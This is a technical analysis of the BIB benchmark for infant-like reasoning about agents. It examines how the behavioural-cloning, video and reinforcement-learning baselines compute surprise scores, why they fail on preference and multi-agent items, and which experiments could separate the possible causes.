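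The loss matters most for pairs in which the model should have no expectation about one outcome. Suppose a model in the multi-agent task gives a surprise score of 0.2 when the familiar agent goes to its preferred object and 0.8 when it goes to the other one. If the model gives a new agent 0.5 for either object, it gets both pairs right and, as intended, has no expectation about the new agent. Now suppose it gives the new agent 0.3 for the first object and 0.7 for the second. It has partly transferred the familiar agent's preference to the new agent, but it still gets both pairs right, because the new agent's score is higher than the familiar agent's for the first object (0.3 against 0.2) and lower for the second (0.7 against 0.8).

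A direct test for "no expectation" would compare the new agent's two choices with each other. A sensible viewer has no reason to find either choice more surprising, so the correct result would be an accuracy near 50% and similar surprise scores for the two choices.

### How an average can hide a failure

BIB reports an average over the three instrumental-action subtests, and each subtest has the same weight. Consider two invented models:

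| Subtest | Model that goes straight to the object | Model that usually connects key and barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 98 | 80 |
| Inconsequential barrier | 96 | 80 |
| Blocking barrier | 50 | 80 |
| Average | 81.3 | 80 |

The first model has the higher average, even though it follows a rule that ignores the key. Pooling all the pairs would make this problem worse, because the no-barrier subtest has about three times as many pairs as either of the others. The first model's overall score would then be 88%.

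When Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE without the instrumental episodes, its instrumental average rose from 71.5% to 80.4%, although no training episode showed a key being used. Its score on the inconsequential barrier rose from 52.4% to 92.7%, while its score on the blocking barrier fell from 83.5% to 63.6%. The researchers attribute the higher average to simple rules that work when the barrier doesn't matter. Anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that leaving out the relevant training had improved the model's understanding of instrumental actions.

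### Judging one video at a time

Outside a benchmark, an observer sees an agent's behaviour without a matched alternative to compare it with. To call that behaviour odd, the observer needs an absolute standard, such as a threshold above which a surprise score counts as high.

Riochet and colleagues measured how much harder this is by calculating both the error rate within matched sets and an absolute error rate, which compares the scores of all possible and impossible videos across sets. When an object visibly appeared or vanished, a network that predicted 35 frames ahead had a 7% error rate within sets and a 37% absolute error rate. Some scenes are harder to predict than others, so a possible event in a complicated scene can get a worse score than an impossible event in a simple one. Accuracy also drops in the five invented pairs. When trials are scored by their largest error, the model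 gets 60% of the pairs right, but if every unexpected trial is compared with every expected one, it is right in only 13 of 25 cases, or 52%.

Human raters usually judge single videos. For AGENT, each participant saw either the expected or the surprising version of a trial and rated how surprising it was from 0 to 100. Shu and colleagues then adjusted the ratings for differences in how people used the scale and applied their pairwise formula. One person's ratings gave the right order 91% of the time. When they averaged each video's ratings across participants, every sampled pair was in the right order. These results support the answer key, but they do not show that people found the surprising videos very surprising.

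A physics benchmark, *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (2021), classifies each video separately. It counts a video as surprising to a participant if the rating is at or above that participant's own average. This is reasonable because participants saw equal numbers of surprising and expected scenes. In ordinary life, where most behaviour is unsurprising, the same threshold would label far too much of it as surprising. The average human ratings had an AUC of 0.938, so people can identify surprising videos fairly well without a matched pair. An AUC for models on BIB would show whether their surprise scores are informative outside the pairs.

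### Measuring surprise where the violation occurs

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) points out that surprise scores rely on the assumption that a model which has learned how the world works will have lower surprise on plausible videos. Benchmarks are used to make the reverse inference, from lower surprise to better understanding. That inference is weaker because the extra error on an implausible video might come from a part of the video unrelated to the violation.

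One remedy is to measure surprise only where it should occur. *LeWorldModel* (2026) does this with simulated scenes in which an object suddenly jumps to a random place. It compares the model's surprise at the frames where the jump occurs with its surprise at the same frames of an undisturbed video.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, restrict the measurement in space as well. For each pair of physics videos, they find the first frame at which the relevant object looks different in the two versions, and mark the regions where it differs from that frame on. They compare prediction errors inside those regions with the usual average over the whole picture. In one pair, the impossible video had the higher error inside the marked region, by 0.0691, but the lower error overall, by 0.0169. The model had reacted to the violation but was wrong on this pair by the usual measure.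 In another pair, the impossible video had the higher error overall, by just 0.0007, but the lower error inside the region.

The two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%) at an early stage in the training of a small V-JEPA model on videos from cameras worn by young children. At that stage the model got only 44% of the pairs right overall and 47% inside the marked regions, so many of the disagreements may have come from near-random guessing. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

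Models that had seemed to do well provide better evidence. On videos testing whether objects move continuously, the accuracy of a model trained on a different set of children's videos fell from about 80% to 54% when Xu and Cai counted errors only in the marked regions. A much larger model's accuracy rose from about 68% to 73%. The first model's good score apparently depended a lot on errors elsewhere in the picture.

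Researchers could adapt part of this method to BIB, because BIB's scene files record the agent's position in every frame. For a preference pair, they could find the step where the paths to A and B separate and check whether the model's largest error occurs there or at some unrelated turn. This would not work for the irrational-agent pairs, because their test trials are identical.

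## How do the behavioural-cloning baselines reach a judgement?

BIB's two behavioural-cloning baselines, BC-MLP and BC-RNN, predict how far and in which direction the agent will move in the next third of a second. Behavioural cloning usually trains a robot or game player to copy an expert, but these models only make predictions. They share most of their parts but differ in how they summarise the eight familiarization trials.

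### One episode, step by step

Take the preference episode with objects A and B. The program samples the video at three frames per second and shrinks each frame from 200 by 200 pixels to 84 by 84. A judgement then takes five steps:

1. The program records the agent's action at each frame as its change of position by the next one. This gives two numbers, one horizontal and one vertical. The limit is 20 pixels in either direction, roughly one grid square, which the program rescales to between −1 and 1. A move of ten pixels to the right is therefore (0.5, 0).
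2. A convolutional network, the state encoder, turns each frame into a vector of 256 numbers.
3. The context encoder takes these vectors and the matching actions from the familiarization trials. It compresses them into the context embedding, a much shorter vector that summarises how this agent has behaved.
4. For each frame of the test trial, a feed-forward network called the policy network combines the frame's vector with the context embedding and outputs a predicted action.
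5. The largest squared difference between the predicted and actual actions becomes the trial's surprise score.

Gandhi and colleagues pretrained the state encoder on the background videos for 350,000 iterations, using a contrastive loss. This loss is low when the vector for one frame helps pick out the vector for a later frame of the same video from among unrelated ones. They also shifted the images slightly at random, which discourages the encoder from relying on exact pixel positions. The method uses no labels, so the encoder gets no direct information about which shape is the agent and which are objects.

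The context encoder and policy network then learn from the squared error between predicted and recorded actions. To build a training example, the version of BIB's code that Bortoletto and colleagues adapted for IRENE shuffles the nine trials of a background episode, sets one aside and picks a random frame from it. The network predicts the action at that frame, with the other eight trials as context.

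In step 4, the model always starts from the agent's actual position, even if it had predicted a different route. Suppose it predicts a trip to A and the agent turns towards B. The error is large at the turn, but a few steps later the agent is beside B, and a model that has learned that agents go to nearby objects will predict the rest of the trip correctly. Most of the error then falls within a few steps, which may be why the baselines scored better with the largest error than with the mean.

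### Two ways to summarise eight trials

BC-MLP's context encoder is a multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network. It encodes state-action pairs one at a time and averages the results:

context = (1/n) × Σ f(stateᵢ, actionᵢ)

Here f is the learned encoder and n is the number of pairs. In the 2021 version, the program draws 30 pairs at random from the familiarization trials during training and 100 at test. If each trial had 12 frames, there would be 96 pairs, so a training example would include fewer than a third of them.

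Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) retrained the baselines in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* and described the averaging slightly differently. Their BC-MLP averages within each trial and then across trials, which gives every trial equal weight. In the 2021 version, longer trials have more weight because they supply more of the pairs.

BC-MLP averages the pairs, so their order has no effect on the result. It therefore cannot distinguish an agent that went to A four times and then to B four times from one that alternated between them. Averaging also discards the record of which object the agent chose in which trial.

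Averaging can even erase a consistent preference. Suppose A is on the left in four trials and on the right in the other four, and the agent always goes to A. The agent's average movement is then close to zero and A's average position is close to the middle, so these two averages don't show the preference. The average keeps this information only if f first combines the movement and the object's position in each pair into a feature such as "moving towards A".

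BC-RNN uses a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence both forwards and backwards, carrying information from step to step. It reads up to 30 steps from each trial, or ten seconds of video, and uses the output at the last step as its summary of the trial. The backward half of this output is computed from only the final frame, which is still useful because it shows which object the agent reached.

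The program then averages the eight summaries. BC-RNN can therefore use the order of steps within a trial, but not the order of the trials or which choice belonged to which trial. This should matter little for BIB's preference items, because the agent makes the same choice every time. It matters more in the multiple-agent background episodes, where one agent replaces another partway through and the average mixes both agents' behaviour.

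The code that Bortoletto and colleagues released for IRENE appears to contain a mistake in how it selects each trial's output. It processes many trials at once and pads the outputs of shorter trials with zeros to match the longest. It then takes the output at the last position, which is a real output for the longest trial and zero for every shorter one. At test, the context would come from only one or a few of the eight trials. In training, the example script puts 32 episodes in a batch, and the short no-navigation preference episodes would usually supply only zeros when batched with longer ones. If BC-RNN has the same line, it used far less of the familiarization than its description implies.

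### What the baselines take from ToMnet

The context embedding comes from an earlier network. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, designed ToMnet to learn about agents purely by observing many of them. It has three parts:

- The character net encodes each past episode separately and adds up the results. The sum is the equivalent of BIB's context embedding.
- The mental state net encodes what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
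- The prediction net combines both with the current scene. Its outputs include a probability for each possible next action and for each object the agent might end up at.

Rabinowitz and colleagues compare what the trained network has learned about agents in general to a Bayesian prior, and its embedding of a particular agent to a posterior. According to Mao and colleagues, ToMnet-G, the neural baseline for AGENT, has the same three modules as that network.

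Unlike ToMnet, BC-MLP and BC-RNN have no mental state net, so their predictions depend on the familiarization trials and a single current frame. They also average across the familiarization trials, whereas ToMnet sums. A sum grows with the number of trials, but this makes little difference here because there are always eight. A more important difference is that the cloning models predict one movement, while ToMnet predicts a probability for each possible movement.

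ToMnet learned agents' preferences in an experiment by Rabinowitz and colleagues, who put agents in 11-by-11 grids with walls and four objects. Each agent had its own rewards for the objects and planned the best route given them. When the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, agents with different favourite objects occupied visibly different regions of the embedding space, although the network had never been given the rewards.

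In one variant, a fifth of the agents incurred a heavy penalty for moving, so they mostly went to the nearest object. If ToMnet had seen an agent take a long route to an object, it predicted that the agent would seek out that object again from anywhere in the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet's prediction leaned more towards whatever was nearby. The network had learned to treat a choice as stronger evidence of a preference when the agent took a long route to make it.

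ToMnet's results are good evidence that a network of this general kind can represent preferences and use them to predict a route. But ToMnet's training included agents that crossed a grid to reach one of several objects, which is also what its test required. BIB deliberately keeps navigation and choice apart in training, so ToMnet's results are much weaker evidence that such a network could combine the two without being trained on the combination.

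### From a predicted movement to a ranking

Squared error has a particular effect when two movements are possible. Let **a** be the agent's next movement if it is going to A, and **b** its movement if it is going to B. Suppose the model has in effect learned that A has probability p. The prediction **m** with the lowest average error is the one that minimises

p × |**a** − **m**|² + (1 − p) × |**b** − **m**|²

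Setting the derivative to zero gives

**m** = p**a** + (1 − p)**b**

The best prediction is thus a blend of the two movements, weighted by their probabilities. Subtracting it from each possible movement gives the two errors:

- If the agent goes to A, the error is (1 − p)² × |**a** − **b**|².
- If the agent goes to B, the error is p² × |**a** − **b**|².

The factor |**a** − **b**|² is the same in both, so the trip to B gets the higher surprise score exactly when p is greater than one half.

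As an invented example, suppose p is 0.6. A is to the right, so **a** is (1, 0), and B is straight up, so **b** is (0, 1). The model predicts (0.6, 0.4), a diagonal movement that matches neither trip. Averaged over the two coordinates, the squared error is 0.16 if the agent goes to A and 0.36 if it goes to B. The model gets the pair right, as it would if p were 0.51 or 0.99, but it would get the pair wrong if p were 0.49.

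The rule assumes only one likely movement towards each object, and that the largest error in each trial occurs where the routes separate. If the model badly mistimes a later turn on the way to A, that error can determine the judgement for the pair instead.

The rule also fails when two routes to the same object are equally good. Suppose a wall stands between the agent and A, and the model gives probabilities of 0.4 to passing the wall on the left, 0.4 to passing it on the right, and 0.2 to going straight up to B. The left and right movements cancel, leaving a prediction of (0, 0.2). The error is 0.52 if the agent sets off for A by either route, but only 0.32 if it goes to B. The model would get the pair wrong despite giving A a probability of 0.8. ToMnet's type of output avoids this problem because it keeps the three probabilities separate, so B remains the least likely.

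In multi-agent pairs, both versions end at the same object, so the condition for a correct judgement changes. Let p be the probability of A for the familiar agent and q the probability for the new one. The errors are proportional to (1 − p)² and (1 − q)² when both agents go to A, and to p² and q² when both go to B. The model gets both pairs right whenever p is greater than q, even if both are below one half. To do this, the policy network has to detect that the agent in the current frame looks different from the one in the familiarization trials and give the context embedding less weight.

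One line in IRENE's test script seems intended to give half credit when both versions have the same surprise score, but Python evaluates the addition before the comparison, so a tie earns full credit. A model that ignored familiarization would therefore score 100% on the irrational-agent pairs.

### The video and reinforcement-learning baselines

BIB's third baseline, Video-RNN, predicts the whole next frame. It encodes the familiarization trials much as BC-RNN does, but without the recorded actions, and averages the encodings into a vector of 16 numbers. It copies this vector to every position of a 64-by-64 image and combines it with the current frame. A U-Net, a convolutional network that takes in an image and outputs another, then predicts the next frame from the result.

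Squared error also blends the possible outcomes here, but in pixels. In one background trial, the predicted frame showed the agent heading for its preferred object, with a fainter blur near the other one. This blend preserves more information than an average of two movements because it leaves an image of the agent in both places. However, most of the picture barely changes between frames, so much of the training goes into reproducing the background.

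Gandhi and colleagues also tried offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings how to get more reward. They had to define the reward themselves. They used a flat penalty of 100 until the agent is within about one grid square of its goal, and then a penalty equal to the remaining distance. The method first learns to copy the recorded behaviour, then favours actions with higher expected reward. Its surprise score depends on how improbable the observed actions were.

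This baseline's context encoder received the reward along with the states and actions. The reward effectively identified the goal, which infants and the cloning models have to work out. Despite this advantage, the baseline did not improve on behavioural cloning. The background agents already behave like reliable experts, so a model has little to gain by departing from what they do.

Stojnić and colleagues excluded standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, because it needs to control agents in the test environment, whereas infants only watch. The method guesses a reward, finds out how an agent pursuing it would behave, and adjusts the guess until that behaviour matches the recordings. The researchers also excluded ordinary reinforcement learning, because it needs both control of agents in the test environment and a reward.

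Their reasoning rules out certain algorithms, but not inferring what an agent wants. A program that knew where the walls and objects were could calculate the best route to each object without moving BIB's agent. Stojnić and colleagues point to a different obstacle for such methods, which is that the agents and objects in a video aren't labelled.

### What the validation errors show

Before the evaluation, Gandhi and colleagues measured each model's mean squared error on background episodes that they had held back from training:

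| Background task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-object | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| No-navigation preference | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Single-object multiple-agent | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Agent-blocked instrumental | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An error of 0.01 means a prediction is off by about two pixels in the original video. The cloning models' errors of 0.02 to 0.05 correspond to roughly three to four and a half pixels, while the agent can move up to 20 pixels per step. Video-RNN's errors, measured in pixel brightness, were between 0.0002 and 0.0009.

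Stojnić and colleagues report an error of about 0.03 for the retrained cloning models, which they describe as 0.8% of the maximum of 4. Comparing the error with the maximum makes it look small, because a model reaches 4 only if it predicts a full-speed diagonal movement when the agent makes the opposite one. A model that always predicted no movement would have an error of only 0.5 when the agent moved at full speed along a row.

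The low errors show that the models learned a lot about how agents move. But only the no-navigation preference task requires a model to use the familiarization trials, and even there a model can have a low average error without knowing the agent's preferences. If the agent could move at full speed towards either of two objects, in directions at right angles to each other, a model that gives each object a probability of one half has an error of 0.25. If such choices made up 8% of the frames and the model predicted everything else perfectly, its average error would be 0.02.

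The retraining gives more reason to doubt BC-RNN. Stojnić and colleagues trained each model five times and found that BC-RNN did about ten times worse than BC-MLP on the preference task, although the two models' 2021 errors were the same to two decimal places. The zero-padding mistake is one possible cause if BC-RNN's code also contains it. Among the background tasks, BC-RNN's success was least secure on the preference task, the only one that tests memory of what the agent chose.

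To measure how much a model relies on familiarization, one could remove the context embedding, retrain the model and see how much its error rises. Rabinowitz and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that ToMnet predicted its most complex agents best with both the character net and the mental state net. For BIB, the comparison would be most informative if it used only frames where the agent has not yet committed to an object.

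Validation error also averages over frames, while the surprise score depends on the frame with the largest error. In a trial of 20 steps, a model could predict 19 movements perfectly, make an error of 1.0 on the other, and still average 0.05. If that error came at the choice between A and B, it would determine the model's judgement of the pair.

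## Why do the baselines fail on preference and multi-agent items?

None of BIB's baselines clearly beats guessing on either task. Gandhi and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Preference | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| BC-MLP | 26.3 | 48.7 |
| BC-RNN | 48.3 | 48.2 |
| Video-RNN | 47.6 | 50.3 |
| Video-RNN, new shapes | 47.4 | 50.0 |
| Video-RNN, 3D videos | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 45.7 | 52.2 |

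On 1,000 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 47% and 53%. All the multi-agent scores are in that range. On the preference task, BC-MLP scores far below that range and the reinforcement-learning model slightly below it, so both choose the wrong answer more often than guessing would.

Video-RNN scores about the same with new shapes and in 3D, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because its accuracy was already near chance and could hardly fall further. Unfamiliar shapes can't be the main problem, since the model also fails with shapes it saw in training.

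### The same place or the nearer object

BC-MLP seems to predict that the agent will go back to the same place. This rule predicts the trip to B, so a model that always followed it would score 0%. A model that followed it in about 47% of pairs and guessed in the rest would score 26.3% on average, which matches BC-MLP's score.

Stojnić and colleagues trained five copies of the model from different random starting weights and again found that it treated places, not objects, as the agent's goals, so the result was not an accident of one training run.

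The score alone can't distinguish a preferred place from a preferred direction, because the agent always starts from the same spot. But BC-MLP does well on the path-control items, where repeating the old detour is wrong, so it is better described as predicting an efficient trip to the usual destination than as replaying the familiar route.

BC-RNN and Video-RNN fail differently. Gandhi and colleagues found that these recurrent models predict that the agent will go to the nearer object in about 70% of preference trials. If the preferred object is nearer in half the trials, the models predict it 70% of the time in that half and 30% of the time in the other half, which averages to 50%. The average would be the same for any percentage, so predicting by distance is no more accurate than guessing when the distances are balanced.

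The 70% figure also overstates the strength of the rule. Choosing at random would pick the nearer object half the time, so a model that followed the rule in 40% of trials and chose at random in the other 60% would also reach 70%. The accuracy scores show that preferences did not decide many of the remaining trials. If preferences had decided even a tenth of all pairs, and the models had guessed on the rest, accuracy would have been about 55%.

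On the inaccessible-goal task, a model that follows the nearer-object rule, always predicting a trip to the nearest reachable object, should score about 75% without learning any preference. BC-MLP, BC-RNN and Video-RNN scored roughly that, at 76.9%, 81.6% and 74.0%. The match is imperfect evidence that the models follow the rule, because Video-RNN often predicted a trip to the object behind the walls, which the rule excludes.

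The baselines could have learned the nearer-object rule from the background episodes, because it fits most of the agent's behaviour there. In 18,000 of the 28,000 episodes there is only one goal object, so the nearest object is also the right one. The other 10,000 episodes start with two objects beside the agent, but once the agent steps towards one, that object is nearer, so only the first step requires any knowledge of the agent's preference.

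The training data gives much less support for the same-place rule. Objects change places between trials in the no-navigation preference episodes, so an agent's previous destination is a poor predictor of its next one. Gandhi and colleagues call BC-MLP's failure surprising for this reason.

### Misleading cues in imitation learning

Researchers who train robots and driving systems by imitation have seen this kind of error before. A cloned policy can match an expert's actions by relying on something that occurs alongside the real cause of those actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls this causal misidentification and describes it as a fundamental problem that arises naturally.

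The standard example, repeated in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), is a driving model whose input shows both the road and the dashboard. The dashboard's brake indicator lights up when the driver brakes, and a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. The model learns to brake when the light is already on instead of in response to things on the road. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) deals with a related "inertia problem", in which a cloned driving policy tends to keep doing whatever the car was already doing. Earlier researchers had also traced this problem mainly to spurious correlations.

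The nearer-object rule closely resembles the brake light. The light is on because the driver is braking, and an object is near because the agent has been heading for it. Both cues are effects of what the model should be tracking. They predict the next step very well once the behaviour is under way, but they come too late to predict when the driver will start braking or which object a BIB agent will commit to.

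Unlike BIB's models, a driving model acts on its predictions, so a mistake changes what it sees next and can lead to further mistakes. BIB's models never control the agent and always predict from its real position, so their errors cannot accumulate and the misleading cue is their only problem.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, explains that a cloned policy can get worse with access to more data if it relies on variables that did not cause the expert's actions. For example, BC-MLP scores 26.3% on the preference task after eight familiarization trials that contain the right answer. Without those trials it should score about 50%, because it would have no way to know the agent's old destination.

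The survey also describes experiments on three robot tasks in which models learned a reward function from human comparisons of behaviour. The models picked up the wrong causes even from large numbers of comparisons. Another 28,000 episodes from BIB's four training tasks would probably not remove the nearer-object rule either, because the new and old episodes would fit the rule equally well.

### When place and object go together

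The same-place rule has a more obvious explanation. In a preference item's familiarization trials, the preferred object is always in roughly the same place, so the agent's behaviour fits a preference for either the object or the place.

A small linear model shows the difficulty. Suppose a model scores each possible destination by

score = w₁ × object + w₂ × place

Here "object" is +1 if the destination holds the object that the agent chose before, and −1 if it holds the other one. "Place" is +1 if the destination is where the agent went before, and −1 if it isn't. During familiarization the two variables are equal, so the score is (w₁ + w₂) × object, and weights of 1 and 0 fit the eight trials as well as weights of 0 and 1. After the objects switch places, the variables have opposite signs and the score becomes (w₁ − w₂) × object. The model then predicts the trip to A only if w₁ is greater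 than w₂.

*CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from visual demonstrations, also uses a linear model to make this point. In its example, only a cup matters to the task, but the robot may learn to infer the cup's position from a nearby bowl. Its actions are then correct only while the relation between the cup and the bowl stays the same.

But the robot's misleading correlation is in its training data, whereas BC-MLP's training data should have broken the link between object and place. The link returns only in the familiarization trials, after the network's weights are fixed. So the correlation explains how a place rule could fit those trials, but not why BC-MLP gives place more weight than the object.

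One possible reason is the averaging in its context encoder. The encoder might represent a step with a feature that mixes object and place, such as "moving towards a blue shape at the upper left". The places vary in the training episodes, so averaging over the trials would blur the place and leave the colour. In a preference item the place is the same in all eight trials, so the average would preserve it. The policy network would then receive a much stronger signal about place than it usually did in training, and could respond in ways that training never corrected. This is a guess, but examining the context embeddings could test it.

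The encoder alone can't explain BC-MLP's low preference score. Like BC-MLP, the reinforcement-learning baseline has a feed-forward context encoder and samples 100 steps from the familiarization trials at test, yet it scores 45.7% on preference items, compared with 26.3% for BC-MLP. The reinforcement-learning baseline differs from BC-MLP in several ways, including its loss and the reward information in its context, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

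The correlation between place and object also cannot explain why the recurrent models fail on preference items. If the models had relied on either cue, they would have scored well above or well below 50%.

### Training with objects close to the agent

Gandhi and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the recurrent models' failures. Agents in training choose between objects right beside them, so the recurrent network that summarises each trial may struggle with the longer trips in the evaluation.

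BC-MLP's results are some evidence for this explanation. BC-MLP encodes each step separately, so long trials should not cause the same problem, and it is the only cloning model whose preference score clearly depends on the familiarization trials.

The recurrent models' training included some long sequences, because the 10,000 single-object episodes include trips across the grid. But it never required them to infer from a long trial which of two objects the agent had chosen.

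A later experiment also makes the recurrent network a less likely cause of the failure. Bortoletto and colleagues built IRENE with a transformer as its context encoder, then replaced the transformer with an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that BC-RNN uses. The preference score was 48.5% with the transformer and 48.2% with the LSTM. The padding mistake in IRENE's code may have affected the LSTM version, in which case its score is not a fair test of LSTMs. But the transformer's score still shows that removing the recurrent network isn't enough to fix the failure on preference items.

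The gap in distance could also cause failures later, in the policy network. In training, the context embedding helps only when two objects are beside the agent. Whenever an object is far away, it is the only goal object in the scene, so the policy network can ignore the context and may have learned to do so. If so, even a perfect summary of the agent's preference would not help on a preference item, because the policy network would not use it for distant objects.

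The reinforcement-learning baseline slightly supports this second explanation. Its context includes the reward, which effectively marks the goal, so the model didn't need to interpret a long sequence to find where each trip ended. It still failed, which suggests that finding the goal in the familiarization trials was not the only difficulty.

### Did BC-RNN learn preferences in the first place?

Explanations based on distance can be right only if the models learned preferences in training and then failed to apply them. The two papers on the baselines disagree about whether BC-RNN learned preferences at all.

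In 2021, both cloning models had an error of 0.02 on the preference training task. Gandhi and colleagues called the recurrent models' failure at test especially striking because of this success. But when Stojnić and colleagues retrained the models, BC-RNN did about ten times worse than BC-MLP on that task, the only one on which either cloning model did badly.

If BC-MLP's error was again about 0.02, BC-RNN's would have been about 0.2, close to the 0.25 that comes from an even guess between two full-speed moves at right angles. An error of that size would be consistent with BC-RNN having learned almost nothing about which object the agent preferred, though the comparison is rough because the reported error is an average over whole trials.

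The 2023 result deserves more weight because it comes from five training runs. If it also holds for the 2021 model, BC-RNN failed on the preference items because it had learned nothing about preferences that it could transfer, and neither distance nor trial length would have mattered.

Gandhi and colleagues show two of Video-RNN's predictions on preference episodes from the training task. In both, the model rates a trip to the preferred object as more likely, although it also gives some weight to the other object. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that Video-RNN did learn something about preferences and failed to apply it when the objects were farther away. The two recurrent models may have reached almost the same test score for different reasons.

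### What the loss rewards

The cloning models can remove most of their squared error without learning about preferences, because predicting the agent's actions requires information about the preferred object only at steps where the agent has not yet committed to an object.

These steps are a small part of the training data. If training examples come evenly from all the episodes, about 36% of them are from the no-navigation preference task. If a trial in that task lasts six frames and the agent's choice is visible after the first, only about 6% of all training examples would require the model to use the agent's preference.

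Still, a model must identify the goal to get the lowest error on those examples, and BC-MLP's low error on the preference episodes suggests that it learned to do so. A weak training signal for identifying the goal might explain why BC-RNN learned so little in the 2023 runs, but not why a model that had learned about preferences would stop using them at test.

A later model provides the best evidence that the loss matters. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions*, trained their video transformer to predict the agent's next position, and added a second loss term for reconstructing the whole next frame, because transformers may ignore which agent is which unless training penalises this. They report that the added term improved performance on tasks such as preference. Since the rest of the network stayed the same, the change in the loss probably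 caused the improvement.

Frame reconstruction can't be sufficient, though, because Video-RNN learns only by reconstructing frames and does no better than guessing. The video transformer, which reaches 80.8% on the preference items, also represents the agent's next position as a map of 21 by 21 cells. It can therefore mark two possible destinations separately, where the cloning models have to average two movements. Hein and Diepold's results don't show how much the map, the reconstruction and the attention mechanism each contribute to the improvement over the baselines.

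The video transformer did almost as well with one familiarization trial as with eight, so a single clear choice is apparently enough for a network that can use it. This makes it less likely that the baselines fail because averaging over eight trials obscures the preference.

### Why multi-agent items need a preference tied to an identity

To pass the multi-agent items, a model has to learn a preference and apply it only to the agent that showed it. A model could answer the items by learning that the grey agent chooses A, but not by learning only that A gets chosen.

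Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Bayesian model is built to keep a separate set of preferences for each agent, and it gets more than 99% right on both tasks. The baselines have only one context embedding per episode. It could in principle include the agent's appearance, but nothing in the design separates that from the agent's preference.

The training also does not encourage a network to make the separation. The only background task with more than one agent has a single object, so both agents go to it. The other 24,000 episodes have one agent each. Knowing which agent is moving does not help predict which object it will go to in any of the 28,000 episodes.

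A network that applied the first agent's preferences to every later agent would make no extra error in training. If anything, it could learn from the multiple-agent episodes that a new agent will behave like the one it replaced. To succeed on the multi-agent items, a network must rely on its design or on knowledge from a source other than this training.

Hein and Diepold also point out that both agents share the same goal in training. Their video transformer learned preferences but got only 49.2% on the multi-agent items. In 27.9% of cases, its predicted frames showed the familiar agent where the input showed the new one, so information from familiarization had overridden what was visible in the test trial. This is direct evidence that the video transformer mixed up agents, which may explain its low score. The baselines may have had a different problem. The recurrent baselines, for example,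 had apparently not learned any preference that they could have assigned to the wrong agent.

### How ignoring identity leads to 50%

Both versions of a multi-agent pair end at the same kind of object. A model that ignores which agent is acting therefore assigns about the same surprise to both trips, whether it learned a strong preference or none.

Small effects of the new agent's colour or shape then determine which score is higher. If these effects are unrelated to the right answer, the model gets about half the pairs right.

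The nearer-object rule gives 50% accuracy on both tasks, but for different reasons. On a preference item, it makes a definite prediction that is right about half the time. On a multi-agent item with the objects in matching positions, it makes the same prediction for both versions, so it cannot choose between them. Splitting the pairs by which object is nearer would therefore reveal use of the rule on the preference task but not on the multi-agent task.

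A high multi-agent score isn't conclusive either. The 2021 paper describes outcomes for both destinations, but *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) describes only pairs in which the agents go to the object the familiar agent did not prefer. If the released items are all of this kind, the new agent's trip should always get the lower surprise score. A model could then get every pair right by making smaller errors for unfamiliar agents, even if it had learned nothing about preferences.

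Bortoletto and colleagues gave one variant of IRENE information only about which shapes were next to each other, and it got 98.2% of the multi-agent pairs right but only 49.8% of the preference pairs. It may have learned preferences that it could use only when the objects' places varied during familiarization, or it may have learned only to react to a change of agent.

Full IRENE also does well on multi-agent items but no better than guessing on preference items. The video transformer shows the opposite pattern, so a network can overcome either failure without overcoming the other. The 11-month-olds whom Stojnić and colleagues tested did not give the benchmark's answer on the multi-agent items, so infants are not a simple standard here.

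### Experiments that could separate the causes

What Gandhi, Stojnić and their colleagues measured is the accuracy on each task, the errors in training and how often the recurrent models predict the nearer object. The reasons remain conjectures because the models, and the training and test episodes, differ in several ways at once. An experiment that changed one thing at a time could decide between them:

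| What to change | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Vary the objects' places during the familiarization trials of preference items | BC-MLP should rise above 50% if the link between place and object was the only obstacle, and stay near 50% if it had learned nothing about the object |
| Start the agent from a new spot in the test trial | Whether BC-MLP expects a return to the old place or a repeat of the old direction |
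| Train a simple classifier to name the preferred object from the context embedding | If it succeeds, the context encoder found the preference and the policy network failed to use it |
| Combine familiarization trials with nearby objects and a test trial with distant ones, then the reverse | Failure only on the first combination would point to the policy network, and failure only on the second to the context encoder |
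| Make the agent pause in trials with nearby objects | Whether long sequences cause trouble even when distances are short |
| Have the cloning models give a probability to each of the agent's eight possible moves | Whether averaging different movements into one prediction causes the errors |
| Add training episodes with two objects and two agents that want different things | Whether the baselines can tie preferences to agents when the training requires it |

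The first experiment might not need new videos, because objects already appear in varied places during the familiarization trials of the multi-agent task. If the evaluation set includes the familiar agent's trips to both objects, an evaluator could pair these two outcomes and leave out the new agent. This would test preference without letting a model use an object's location as a proxy for the object.

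*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) offers a more systematic version of the same idea. It uses changes in the starting conditions to find misleading inputs, then hides them from the model. Under certain conditions, the method provably never hides an input that affects the expert's actions. A program controls every starting position in BIB's episodes, so researchers could easily make such changes. They would need to hide the agent's old destination but not all locations, because a model needs to know where A is to predict a trip to it.

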